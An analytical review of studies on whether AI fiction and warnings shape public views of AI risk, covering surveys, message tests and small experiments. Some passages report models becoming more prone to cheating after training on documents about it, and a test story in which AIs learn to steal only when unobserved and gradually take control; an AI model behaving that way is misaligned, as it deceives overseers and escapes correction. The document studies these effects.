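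This has some merit, since several heads of AI companies warn that their products could be catastrophic while continuing to raise money. But fear is also the best reason anyone has for stopping them. Yudkowsky, who supplies much of the fear in the film, belongs to an organisation that wants a treaty against building superintelligence, which would go against the companies' interests. Whether the publicity outweighs the threat of regulation depends on how investors and legislators react, and the panel had no evidence on either.

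Like Metro Weekly's distrust of the film's optimists, the objection is about who stands to profit, and it also doesn't address whether the danger is real.

World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* suggests that the films have already served as advertisements for AI to the people who build it. In this account, technologists remember the warnings but disregarded them and took the excitement from the same stories. The essay quotes Nathan in *Ex Machina*, who says that strong AI has been inevitable for decades and that only the date was in doubt. Alex Garland, who wrote the film, made Nathan a villain, but an ambitious programmer could easily take his words as encouragement. The claim about technologists' motives is a guess, though a plausible one.

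Nathan's line also shows how a warning can turn into fatalism, because if AI is inevitable, nobody needs to decide whether to build it. David Kraemer, a cognitive scientist on the Dartmouth panel, said many people feel that AI has "fallen out of the sky" and that they can't control it. The historian Jill Lepore criticized dystopian fiction more broadly in a *New Yorker* passage quoted in Creativity Squared's *Rewriting Our A.I. Future*. She wrote that dystopia used to be "a fiction of resistance" and has become "a fiction of submission", with no vision of a better future and no call to make one.

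In the British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, respondents felt they had no control over how AI develops. The reasons they gave were the power of companies and governments, or a belief that technology follows its own course. That belief might come from films, but people's sense of corporate and government power could come from business news.

Lepore's description fits some works better than others. "The Humans Are Dead" contains no call to action, and nobody in *Universal Paperclips* objects to what happens. But *Slaughterbots* calls for a ban, and Roher tells viewers to call their representatives. A film-maker worried about fatalism can therefore keep the frightening parts and also suggest something viewers can do, though viewers may not believe it would achieve anything.

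### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners who accept that AI could kill everyone think it is a mistake to start with that warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement, and that people will mobilise over harms closer to home. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to involve the public in AI policy.

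The paper gives three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They badly underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and a takeover by superintelligence does not. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

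Seismic's main source is a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

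These figures show that many people care about everyday harms, but not that they care more about these harms than about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own, which makes it as common as concern about jobs. The survey also can't show which message would mobilise people, because it didn't compare people who had read different messages.

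For that, they ran a separate test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

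This is evidence that a sentence about jobs appeals to more Americans than a sentence about extinction. It is weaker evidence about what people would do, because nobody had to sign anything. The method also measures only which message people prefer. Suppose nine people in ten prefer the message about jobs but ignore both, while the tenth is frightened enough by the one about extinction to write to a legislator. The jobs message would win easily, even though only the extinction message led anyone to act.

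The paper contains a similar warning about its best-performing theme, jobs. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly received one about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

Search data supply the best support for Trippenbach and colleagues. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement about the risk in May 2023. In August 2025, newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" then rose sharply, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since only Raine's death had actually happened, but it shows that one identifiable victim can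 lead people to search for information about policy.

The low ranking of AI may already be out of date. In a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). The countries and the question were different from Seismic's, so the two results don't show a trend.

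Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by everyday harms would also help against catastrophe. A legislature shocked by a suicide might require safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could apply to more dangerous systems later. They concede that the legislature might stop at age limits for chatbots. Testing before release would also come too late for a system that escapes while its developers are still using it internally. Campaigners who never mention loss of control have no obvious way to ask for stricter rules.

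It is also unclear what their result means for film-makers. They tested single sentences, and a sentence about extinction is bound to be abstract. A story can show the same danger happening to a particular family in a particular place, so stories may be unusually good at fixing the weakness they found. On the other hand, parents don't need a fictional world to make them care about their children.

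### Stories in the training data

Stories may also affect AI systems themselves, because the text that developers train language models on includes decades of writing about treacherous machines. In a 2025 essay, Alex Turner argued that such text could be self-fulfilling if a model learns from it how an AI is supposed to behave. The same year, researchers at Anthropic reported that training a model on invented documents that merely discussed cheating at its tasks made it more inclined to cheat, though ordinary further training removed the most severe effects. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the first stage of training, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra documents about misaligned AI led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment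 scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without removing them. The extra documents were synthetic, so the experiment shows what deliberately adding such text can do but doesn't measure the effect of existing stories such as *The Terminator*. The result also weakens the case for asking novelists to write more hopeful stories, because developers can add documents about well-behaved AI themselves, which is much easier.

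### More realistic stories, or more hopeful ones

Almost all these critics want different stories about AI rather than none. They disagree about whether the new stories should be more realistic or more hopeful, and they don't all mean the same thing by "realistic."

Some of those calling for different stories want fiction about the AI people already use. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay on short stories of the past decade, finds that the genre has been "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. A story about a machine that wakes up by itself leaves out the decisions people make at every stage of building such a system, from constructing the model to marketing it. The experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed also felt that popular stories keep the public from understanding what the technology can currently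 do.

Harms wants realism too, but about a future superintelligence that grows out of today's chatbots. The difference matters for warning people about AI risk, because an accurate novel about a biased hiring program would satisfy the first group, but its readers would learn nothing about extinction.

The case for hopeful stories starts from what Vicsek and Pinter call the "imagination gap". The students in their study could easily describe a terrible future. About a third did so partly by naming a film and assuming the interviewer would understand, and one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those had referred to it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it.

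When the students described a good future, most became brief and vague. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others described voice-controlled houses or robots that wash the dishes. These good futures differed much less from the present than the bad ones did. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about, and a few said they wanted films about futures worth aiming for.

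Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people are willing to imagine something better but lack the plots to do it with. If they are right, this matters politically, because voters who can picture only disaster can say what they want to prevent but little about what they want instead. It could matter even to someone who cares only about preventing extinction, since a treaty against superintelligence would require people to give up a great deal of promised medicine and wealth, and may be easier to defend if they can picture a good life without superintelligence.

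Finn has seen the same difficulty among experts. He once helped run a workshop for specialists in reducing the danger of nuclear weapons, who found it almost impossible to imagine a world without such weapons, although they were working towards one. He also cites Manjana Milkoreit, who studied United Nations climate negotiators and found that their idea of success was, at best, a lower number for temperature or carbon.

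As a remedy, he proposes what he calls policy futures, which are hopeful, technically plausible stories based on research. Writers develop them with engineers and social scientists, and have to settle questions that a report can leave out, such as who owns the invention, who repairs it, and what happens if someone drops food in it. His best evidence is a single case, in which the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that reading a story by Paolo Bacigalupi led him to notice a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him.

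Another argument is that people's expectations of AI affect how it behaves. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop that made it behave more as they expected. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, asks why science fiction can't give people hope. However, the study concerns conversations with a chatbot, and pleasant expectations would be a poor defence against a system that was only pretending to be friendly.

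The argument for hopeful fiction is weakest on causation. The students may have struggled to imagine good futures because they had seen so few hopeful films. But good futures may be hard for everyone to imagine, including screenwriters, which would explain why there are so few hopeful films. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed people without showing them anything, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also interviewed only students in one city, and don't claim that their percentages apply elsewhere.

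There is a small reason to doubt that a lack of hopeful stories is the whole problem. Finn's favourite example of a hopeful future is *Star Trek*, which has been on television, on and off, since 1966. Yet the few positive films the students mentioned were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. In *Elysium*, machines can cure any disease but only the rich may use them, and Finn lists *Her* among the nightmares. The students may never have watched *Star Trek*, or people may remember it for something other than its pleasant society.

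Hopeful stories could mislead too. Vicsek and Pinter warn that visions said to benefit all of humanity may reflect the interests of wealthy countries, and that technology firms could use them to whitewash their plans. They therefore want many competing visions, and they recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. They admit that such exercises rarely reach anyone outside expert workshops.

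The Future of Life Institute has held a worldbuilding contest for plausible, positive versions of the year 2045, and backed another contest for television scripts in which AI does some good. It also awarded a prize to *Writing Doom*, so it funds both kinds of story. Entries to the worldbuilding contest included an AI that distributes goods fairly and artificial governments that argue for peace. Scripts also have to hold an audience, which is difficult if, as one student remarked, happy people offer little drama. The winning script in the first television contest begins with a murder in a town where AI serves everyone equally.

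## Do science fiction viewers think differently about AI?

Finn and the other critics of AI films assume that the films have influenced people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, doubt it. On the political science website Good Authority, they replied to an earlier newspaper article by Finn, writing that films about evil AI are fun to watch but that "it isn't clear that they have large-scale consequences" for how people think about technology. They think the films may affect devoted fans, including Finn and themselves, but have no measurable effect on anyone else.

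If they are right, films have not made the public fear AI or dismiss its dangers. A blockbuster about superintelligence would then probably do little to change opinion.

### The "killer robots" survey

Young and Carpenter studied this question with a survey, which most people who write about it have not done. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making the decision and are the subject of *Slaughterbots*. They published the research in 2018, so the answers predate ChatGPT by at least four years.

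Some respondents read the phrase "killer robots" and others read a neutral term. Opponents of a ban on these weapons had accused campaigners of using the phrase to scare people. Respondents who read it were no more hostile to the weapons than the others, which suggests that it didn't scare them. Statistical adjustments for other influences on people's attitudes didn't change this result.

Young and Carpenter also showed respondents a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. To test for priming, they showed half the sample the list before the questions about weapons and the other half afterwards. The order had no significant effect across the whole sample.

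The list also measured how much science fiction each person had watched. People who had seen a lot of it were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger still if they got the list first, but only among the most devoted viewers.

The effect of the order is experimental, because half the sample got the list first and half got it last, regardless of their tastes. The greater opposition of heavy viewers is only a correlation, because people chose how many films to watch in the years before the survey. The extra opposition among heavy viewers who saw the list first is better evidence of a cause, but that cause is being reminded of films, and the effect may have worn off by the next day.

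The null results also support a narrower conclusion than the one Young and Carpenter draw. Spending a minute reading a list of titles is a poor substitute for watching a two-hour film. A person who has seen none of the films will still know the Terminator from jokes and newspaper photographs. If the films changed everybody's picture of robots decades ago, a single survey comparing Americans with one another would not reveal it.

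Young and Carpenter also support their view with the answers people gave when asked to explain their opinions in their own words. Only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. This is some evidence that they were thinking about the weapons and not about films. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students suggest.

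### Why the result for fans needs repeating

Researchers should be cautious about an effect that appears in a subgroup but not in the whole sample, partly because subgroups can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 respondents were heavy viewers. About 50 of them would have seen the list first and 50 last, and the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Only a very large difference would be statistically significant, so a significant difference would be likely to overstate the real one.

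The other reason is that researchers can divide a sample in many ways, such as by sex, age or political party. If they examine ten groups in which there is no real effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, even if the researchers are honest.

The result for fans is more credible than most subgroup results, because heavy viewers are an obvious group to examine in a survey about science fiction's influence. A good replication would define heavy viewers in advance and recruit more of them. With about 1,000, half of whom saw the list first, the margin of error would fall from 20 points to about six.

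### How campaigners used the films

Carpenter described a wording test in more detail on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, apparently in 2013. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". YouGov also asked whether they supported a campaign for a ban. One version of the question used the campaign's real name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and the other described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

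The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most respondents opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported the campaign under both descriptions. With 500 people per version, the test could have missed a difference of a few points but not a large one. This may be the same survey that Young and Carpenter describe, which also had 1,000 respondents, so the two null results may not be independent.

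A reader of the blog had the opposite worry, that the name would remind people of *The Terminator* and make a serious subject easy to mock. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little sign of either. However, if the phrase frightened one respondent in ten and made another one in ten scoff, the two effects would cancel out in the average answer.

Wording can matter when it includes an argument. In a reply to Carpenter, Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported that public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. The name "killer robots" gives people no new reason to be for or against them. A film can give people a reason, because its plot can show why somebody built the machine and what went wrong.

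Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners in depth and attended the campaign's main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In her experience, they had chosen the phrase "killer robots" more to interest journalists than to frighten the public, and it seems to have worked. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she attributes most of the comparisons with science fiction to the media and independent bloggers, not to the campaign's member organisations.

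The campaigners did sometimes use films. In February 2014, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website, and a few months later Human Rights Watch published her piece about science fiction becoming reality. They could use a new film to draw attention to the weapons without claiming that the film was accurate.

Carpenter noticed another use for films that no opinion survey would measure. People on opposite sides of a bitter argument about weapons made the same silly jokes about science fiction, which made the argument less tense and reminded everyone that they were the same sort of nerd. If that helped them keep talking, films influenced the debate somewhat without changing anyone's opinion of robots.

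### Two surveys from 2020

Surveys directly about AI are more useful here than surveys about weapons. The most thorough is by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults between 17 and 27 March 2020, and 1,205 of them again between 21 September and 2 October.

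They began by asking what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 11% mentioned a film, series or fictional character. The most common of these was *The Terminator* or Skynet, but only 35 people, fewer than 2% of the sample, mentioned either. Another 13% described AI as something dangerous or out of control, including 56 people (about 3%) who said it would end the world or take over. Robots were by far the most common answer overall, given by 554 people.

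Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention a fictional AI. Each step up a four-step scale, from watching less than a few times a month to watching nearly every day, raised the odds by about a third. (The article prints an odds ratio of 10.02, but this must be a misprint, since the coefficient of 0.28 gives 1.32.) Frequent viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous, and people who mentioned a fictional AI were no more hostile to AI than those who didn't.

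Brewer and colleagues measured attitudes by asking how strongly people supported or opposed developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. They reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means strong support for AI. The average in March was 2.53, which is slightly favourable.

Science fiction viewing had no significant relationship with these attitudes in March, after Brewer and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, politics, religion, news habits and several other factors. They then tested whether viewing predicted how people's attitudes changed by the autumn. Each step up the viewing scale went with 0.02 points more support for AI, with a standard error of 0.03. Between the lightest and heaviest viewers, this estimate is compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 0.1 points less support to about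 0.2 points more. A large overall effect in either direction therefore looks unlikely over those six months.

The coefficient for technology news was 0.10. People who followed this news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favourable than people who hardly followed it, a small difference but clearly above zero. At the time, news coverage of AI was more often positive than negative.

Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, heavy viewers were more favourable to AI than people who watched little science fiction, with predicted scores of 2.89 and 2.30. Among heavy viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were less favourable than those who rarely did, with predicted scores of 1.77 and 2.65.

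With news and conversation each scored from 0 to 3, the published coefficients give the change in support for one extra step of viewing:

change = 0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × conversation)

Multiplying by three gives the predicted difference between the heaviest and the lightest viewers:

| | Rarely discusses technology | Discusses it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | +0.06 | −0.75 |
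| Follows it nearly every day | +0.60 | −0.21 |

Few people can talk about technology every day without following any news about it, as those in the top right corner do. For a person with average habits, the two combinations almost cancel out, and an extra step of viewing changes support by only 0.01. That may be why Brewer and colleagues found no overall relationship.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that viewers learned from positive news to take friendly fictional AIs seriously and to treat menacing ones as far-fetched, while in conversation people dwelt on the menacing ones because they are more exciting to talk about. This is reasonable, but nobody recorded the conversations. The researchers had predicted the combination with news but not the one with conversation, which they explained only after seeing the results. All the combinations together, including one between news and conversation,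 explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes. These results need repeating, as does the result for fans in the "killer robots" survey.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a film's effect depends on the message that comes with it. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which several of them showed people images of menacing AIs, such as Skynet, or of helpful robots, with text presenting AI as a danger or as progress. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing image with a text about danger. A campaigner might conclude that a frightening film needs an accompanying news article or discussion, though still images are very different from a film.

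Nader and colleagues surveyed Americans in the same spring, but their finding about belief in an AI takeover is less useful here than it looks because they compared people by how realistic they thought entertainment was, not by how much they watched. Someone can watch a lot of science fiction and still find it unrealistic.

Neither survey measured opinions about AI risk separately and well enough to settle the question. A person can support AI research and still think that a superintelligence might kill everyone, as many AI researchers do. The dates also matter, because in 2020 hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot, so few people had experience of their own to compare with films. Somebody who based their idea of AI on *I, Robot* in March 2020 may now base it on a program they use at work.

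### A survey about more distant technologies

Researchers have collected data on American science fiction viewers since ChatGPT's release, but the data concern other technologies. Between 2 and 18 February 2024, they asked 1,015 adults about mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable for humans).

Frequent science fiction viewers were more favourable to both mind uploading and terraforming. Each step up a four-step viewing scale went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a five-point scale. Frequent viewers also thought terraforming, but not mind uploading, was more likely to happen. How absorbed people said they became in science fiction explained part of the pattern for terraforming.

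Neither technology exists, so people form an opinion without having used it. In that respect, both are more like superintelligence than the AI of 2020 is. Television has made mind uploading look both wonderful and horrible. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, and in another, a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants. Viewers may have based their opinion on the happier stories. But even a frightening story may make a technology look possible and exciting. If that is true of superintelligence, a film meant to warn people about it could make it appeal to some viewers. However, this was one survey, taken at one time, and people who already liked the idea of living in a computer may have watched more science fiction.

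### People choose what they watch

Self-selection affects all of these surveys, because respondents chose what to watch. Brewer and colleagues partly addressed this by interviewing people twice, in March and in the autumn, and comparing those who had the same attitude in March. Viewers' existing opinions therefore can't fully explain a later difference. But the opinions of people who agreed in March may already have been changing in different ways. A programmer who was growing more enthusiastic about AI at work might also have been watching more science fiction, without either causing the other. In addition, more than a third of the original respondents didn't take part in the autumn.

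Self-selection can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose people who like technology are drawn to science fiction and start out 0.3 points more favourable to AI than everyone else (again, an invented figure). If the films then make them 0.3 points less favourable, a survey will show no difference between viewers and non-viewers, even though the films had the effect a campaigner would want. So the lack of an overall relationship in 2020 doesn't show that the films had no effect.

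*Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias* (Appel, Gabel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, completed by December 2024, on how strongly British and American adults prefer stories that suit their views. In one experiment, 1,326 people answered questions about refugees, then read a short summary of a story about a photographer who meets a refugee. In one version his journey fascinates her, and in the other she learns that he is a criminal. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version and an introduction that called the story either fiction or journalism. Participants then rated how much they would like to read the story. The other experiment, with 1,316 people, did the same for religious faith.

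People preferred stories that agreed with their views, but only when the story was favourable. People who disliked refugees were less willing to read the favourable story about them, while people who liked refugees were as willing as anyone else to read the unfavourable one, about a criminal. The correlation between liking refugees and wanting to read the story was 0.46 for the favourable story, which is strong for research of this kind, and 0.01 for the unfavourable one. For religious faith the figures were 0.43 and 0.01. Appel and colleagues had expected that calling a story fiction would make people more open to views they didn't share, but it made no meaningful difference.

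If the same is true of AI, people who dislike AI will avoid films about lovable robots, and the audience for those films will already be friendly to AI. Self-selection is then a serious problem for any survey of people who watch *Star Trek*. It is a smaller problem for surveys of people who watch *The Terminator*, which should attract people with all sorts of opinions about AI. That would suggest that films warning about AI can reach AI enthusiasts too.

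This is only a guess, though. People already have strong feelings about refugees and religion, and participants said what they would like to read without having to choose or read anything. Appel and colleagues never offered anyone a story about AI. Both experiments included a questionnaire about AI, but only to distract participants from the real subject.

### An experiment with a robot film

Researchers can avoid self-selection by choosing the film for people. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with students in *Meaning Through Fiction*, using two full-length films from 2012. They don't say when they ran the experiment, but it was probably around the summer of 2014, because they matched the films using ratings from then.

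They recruited 65 students but excluded six who already knew or had heard of one of the films and three who didn't complete the follow-up. The remaining 56 had an average age of 21, and 41 were women. Of these, 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film without robots in which three journalists investigate a man who says he has a time machine. Both films are set in the near future and last nearly an hour and a half, and the students found them equally absorbing.

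The students answered questions about humanlike robots that help old people, first straight after the film and again about 16 days later. They used five-point scales to say whether they had a clear idea of what such a robot would do, whether using one fitted their principles, and whether they would want one for themselves or a relative.

The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of these robots, which is a large effect for a single film. Their average was 1.00 point higher than the other group's immediately afterwards and still 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot (the difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later). With so few people, the true effect right after the film could have been substantial in either direction, from about 0.3 points less willing to 0.7 points more.

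Appel, Krause and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film made people more accepting indirectly. Students who saw it had a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers estimate that this indirect effect raised willingness by 0.30 points. However, the study randomized only who saw the film, so the later links could arise because students who already liked robots scored higher on every measure.

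If the chain added 0.30 points and the total effect was only 0.16, the film must also have made students less willing in some other way. Appel, Krause and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can put people off it as well as win them over. If so, a film meant to warn about AI could explain fully what a superintelligence is and leave the audience no more worried, or even keener on having one. With 56 students, though, the gap between the two figures may be due to chance.

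An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, published in 2015, also found that people who read a short story about a robot thought the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. People may learn less from stories with more fantastic settings. Rapp and colleagues, whose work Appel, Krause and colleagues discuss, found in 2014 that readers used information from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories with an ordinary setting. A film set next year in an ordinary office might therefore teach people more about AI than one about time-travelling robots.

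Neither robot experiment measured fear of AI, estimates of catastrophic risk or support for any policy, and the robot in both was harmless or kind. Appel, Krause and colleagues say that a film about a dangerous invention might have had a more negative result. In *Robot and Frank*, the robot helps Frank plan burglaries because planning is good for his mind, which is a small example of misalignment. The students answered questions about help for the elderly, so we can't tell whether any of them noticed this.

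## Tests of videos, stories and talks made to warn about AI

The experiment with *Robot and Frank* provides little evidence about campaign works, because the film was not made as a warning. A few researchers have tested material that warns people about AI. Most used news reports, articles or a public talk, which are easier to test than a film or a novel. Only two used anything like fiction about AI, and both used texts that take a few minutes to read.

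### News videos and articles

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran ten online surveys in December 2022, each with 50 people from the United States or the Netherlands. According to its *Paper Summary*, participants answered the same questions about human extinction before and after watching one video or reading one article. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, a video of Elon Musk, a 500-word article from Vox and two pieces from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. None of the items was fiction, and there was no comparison group.

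Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as raised if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos did better than articles.

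The 40% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only about 7% of participants had put AI on their list at the start, so at least 53% must have left it off both then and minutes after watching or reading a warning about it. Some of them may have accepted the warning but still thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were more likely.

Some items probably worked better than others. The best and worst were 38 percentage points apart, whereas samples of 50 would typically have produced a gap of about 21 points by chance if all ten items had been equally effective. The CNN report seems to have done especially well. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's findings credited Hawking's reputation, and another pointed out that the documentary maker James Barrat speaks very smoothly in it. But the result for a single video doesn't show whether the speaker, the argument, the length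 or the broadcaster made the difference.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans. Awareness rose in 52% of those who saw the item from *The Economist*, compared with 48% for CNBC, CNN and an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and about 30% for an article and a video from Fox News. The Observatory suggested that people are persuaded more by sources they trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four sources, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items.

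That explanation may be unnecessary, because the gap could be due to chance. With samples this small, seven equally effective items would typically show a gap of about 19 points between the highest and lowest, and the actual gap was about 22. The probability estimates don't fit the explanation well either. They rose by about 8 points after the Fox video, much the same as after the *Economist* item, but by only about 4 after a second essay in *Time*. Yudkowsky's essay had the largest effect on this measure, at 11 points. Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rose by between 0.7 points (the Fox video) and 1.5 (*The Economist* and CNN).

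Before seeing any of the items, 12.3% of participants in April listed AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in December. ChatGPT had been in the news in between. The Observatory calls this a growth of 178%, but the growth is 78%, because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9. The two groups weren't quite alike, because only the December group included Dutch people. Both came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and a commenter warned that its American users are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole.

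### What a comparison group would add

Demand effects are hard to avoid when paid participants answer the same questions again right after a warning. People may also find it rude or odd to repeat their earlier answer as if they had ignored what they watched.

People's answers also vary at random, so someone who puts the risk at 10% may put it at 15% five minutes later. Suppose 100 people watched a video about cooking instead, and 15 of them raised their estimate of AI risk while 15 lowered it. A researcher who counted only the increases would conclude that the cooking video had raised awareness in 15% of viewers. Random variation affects averages less because the rises and falls cancel out, so it can't easily explain the Observatory's increase of 6.8 points, though demand effects could explain some of it.

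A group that watched the cooking video would show how much answers change without any warning about AI. It wouldn't remove the demand effect, because people who have just watched a cooking video feel no pressure to give particular answers about AI. To address that effect, researchers can hide the AI questions among others, ask them again weeks later in what looks like an unrelated survey, or measure an action that requires money or effort from the participant.

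Random assignment can't isolate the effect of a warning if every group gets one. In the experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people answer questions before and after reading a randomly assigned packet of news and other material about AI. The packets differ in the technology they cover and in whether they describe it in human terms, but all emphasise risk. The design can therefore show whether the wording matters, but not what effect the warning has.

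A master's student at Oxford did use a control group, in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. The student wrote three articles about catastrophic AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope. The student randomly assigned participants to read one of these articles or to be in the control group. In the control group, 2% gave AI's existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Those readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

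The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant differences between them. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and their support for regulation depended partly on whether they thought it would work. The student warned of having tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and used only one article of each kind. Still, together with Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments on headlines, the dissertation is decent evidence that a short text can change what people say about AI risk straight after reading it.

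### Short stories

Tabi Ward's honours thesis comes closest to testing fiction about AI risk. Ward and her colleagues used ChatGPT's first drafts to write short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and the other describing the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

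Concern rose among readers of both versions. Everyone read something alarming about AI, so this result has the same weakness as the Observatory's. Comparing the versions gives better evidence, because both groups faced the same demand effect and the researchers kept length and tone similar. People who read about an individual ended up more concerned, but only by 0.06 points on the rating scale. The published figures imply a true difference between about 0.01 and 0.11 points. Readers also rated the individual stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for most of the difference.

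So a single victim helps, but far less than people who recommend vivid stories seem to expect. A good novelist might have used the idea more effectively than a team editing a chatbot's drafts.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The other three came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for fiction, though a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera whether or not the story is true. All four stories were about misuse or a faulty product, and none had an AI that its makers could no longer control. A forum reader suspected that making a takeover too specific would put people off, and Ward's experiment provides no evidence against this.

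Noah Wilson did test a story about losing control. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot study, apparently from early 2025, in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts:

- a summary of what experts fear
- an explanation of why AI might take its goals literally and seek power to achieve them
- an analogy with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it
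- a story set in the future in which people gradually lose control of AI

In the story, companies keep training their AIs not to misbehave, and the AIs learn to avoid being caught. One that used to steal money whenever it could now steals only when nobody will notice. People argue about whether to slow down, decide that their competitors wouldn't, and carry on until AIs run companies and countries. This is the only text in these studies whose plot is really about misalignment.

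After about three minutes, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that people's views on AI risk are highly tractable, meaning easy to influence. The study can't support this because it had no control group and Wilson didn't measure anybody's views beforehand. He also asked people afterwards whether the text had affected their concern, which made the study's purpose obvious.

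The answer options add to the problem. People could say they were less concerned, that nothing had changed, or that they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Because three of the five options indicated greater concern, somebody answering at random would report it 60% of the time. In addition, twenty of the participants were friends and relatives who had been listening to Wilson talk about AI risk for months.

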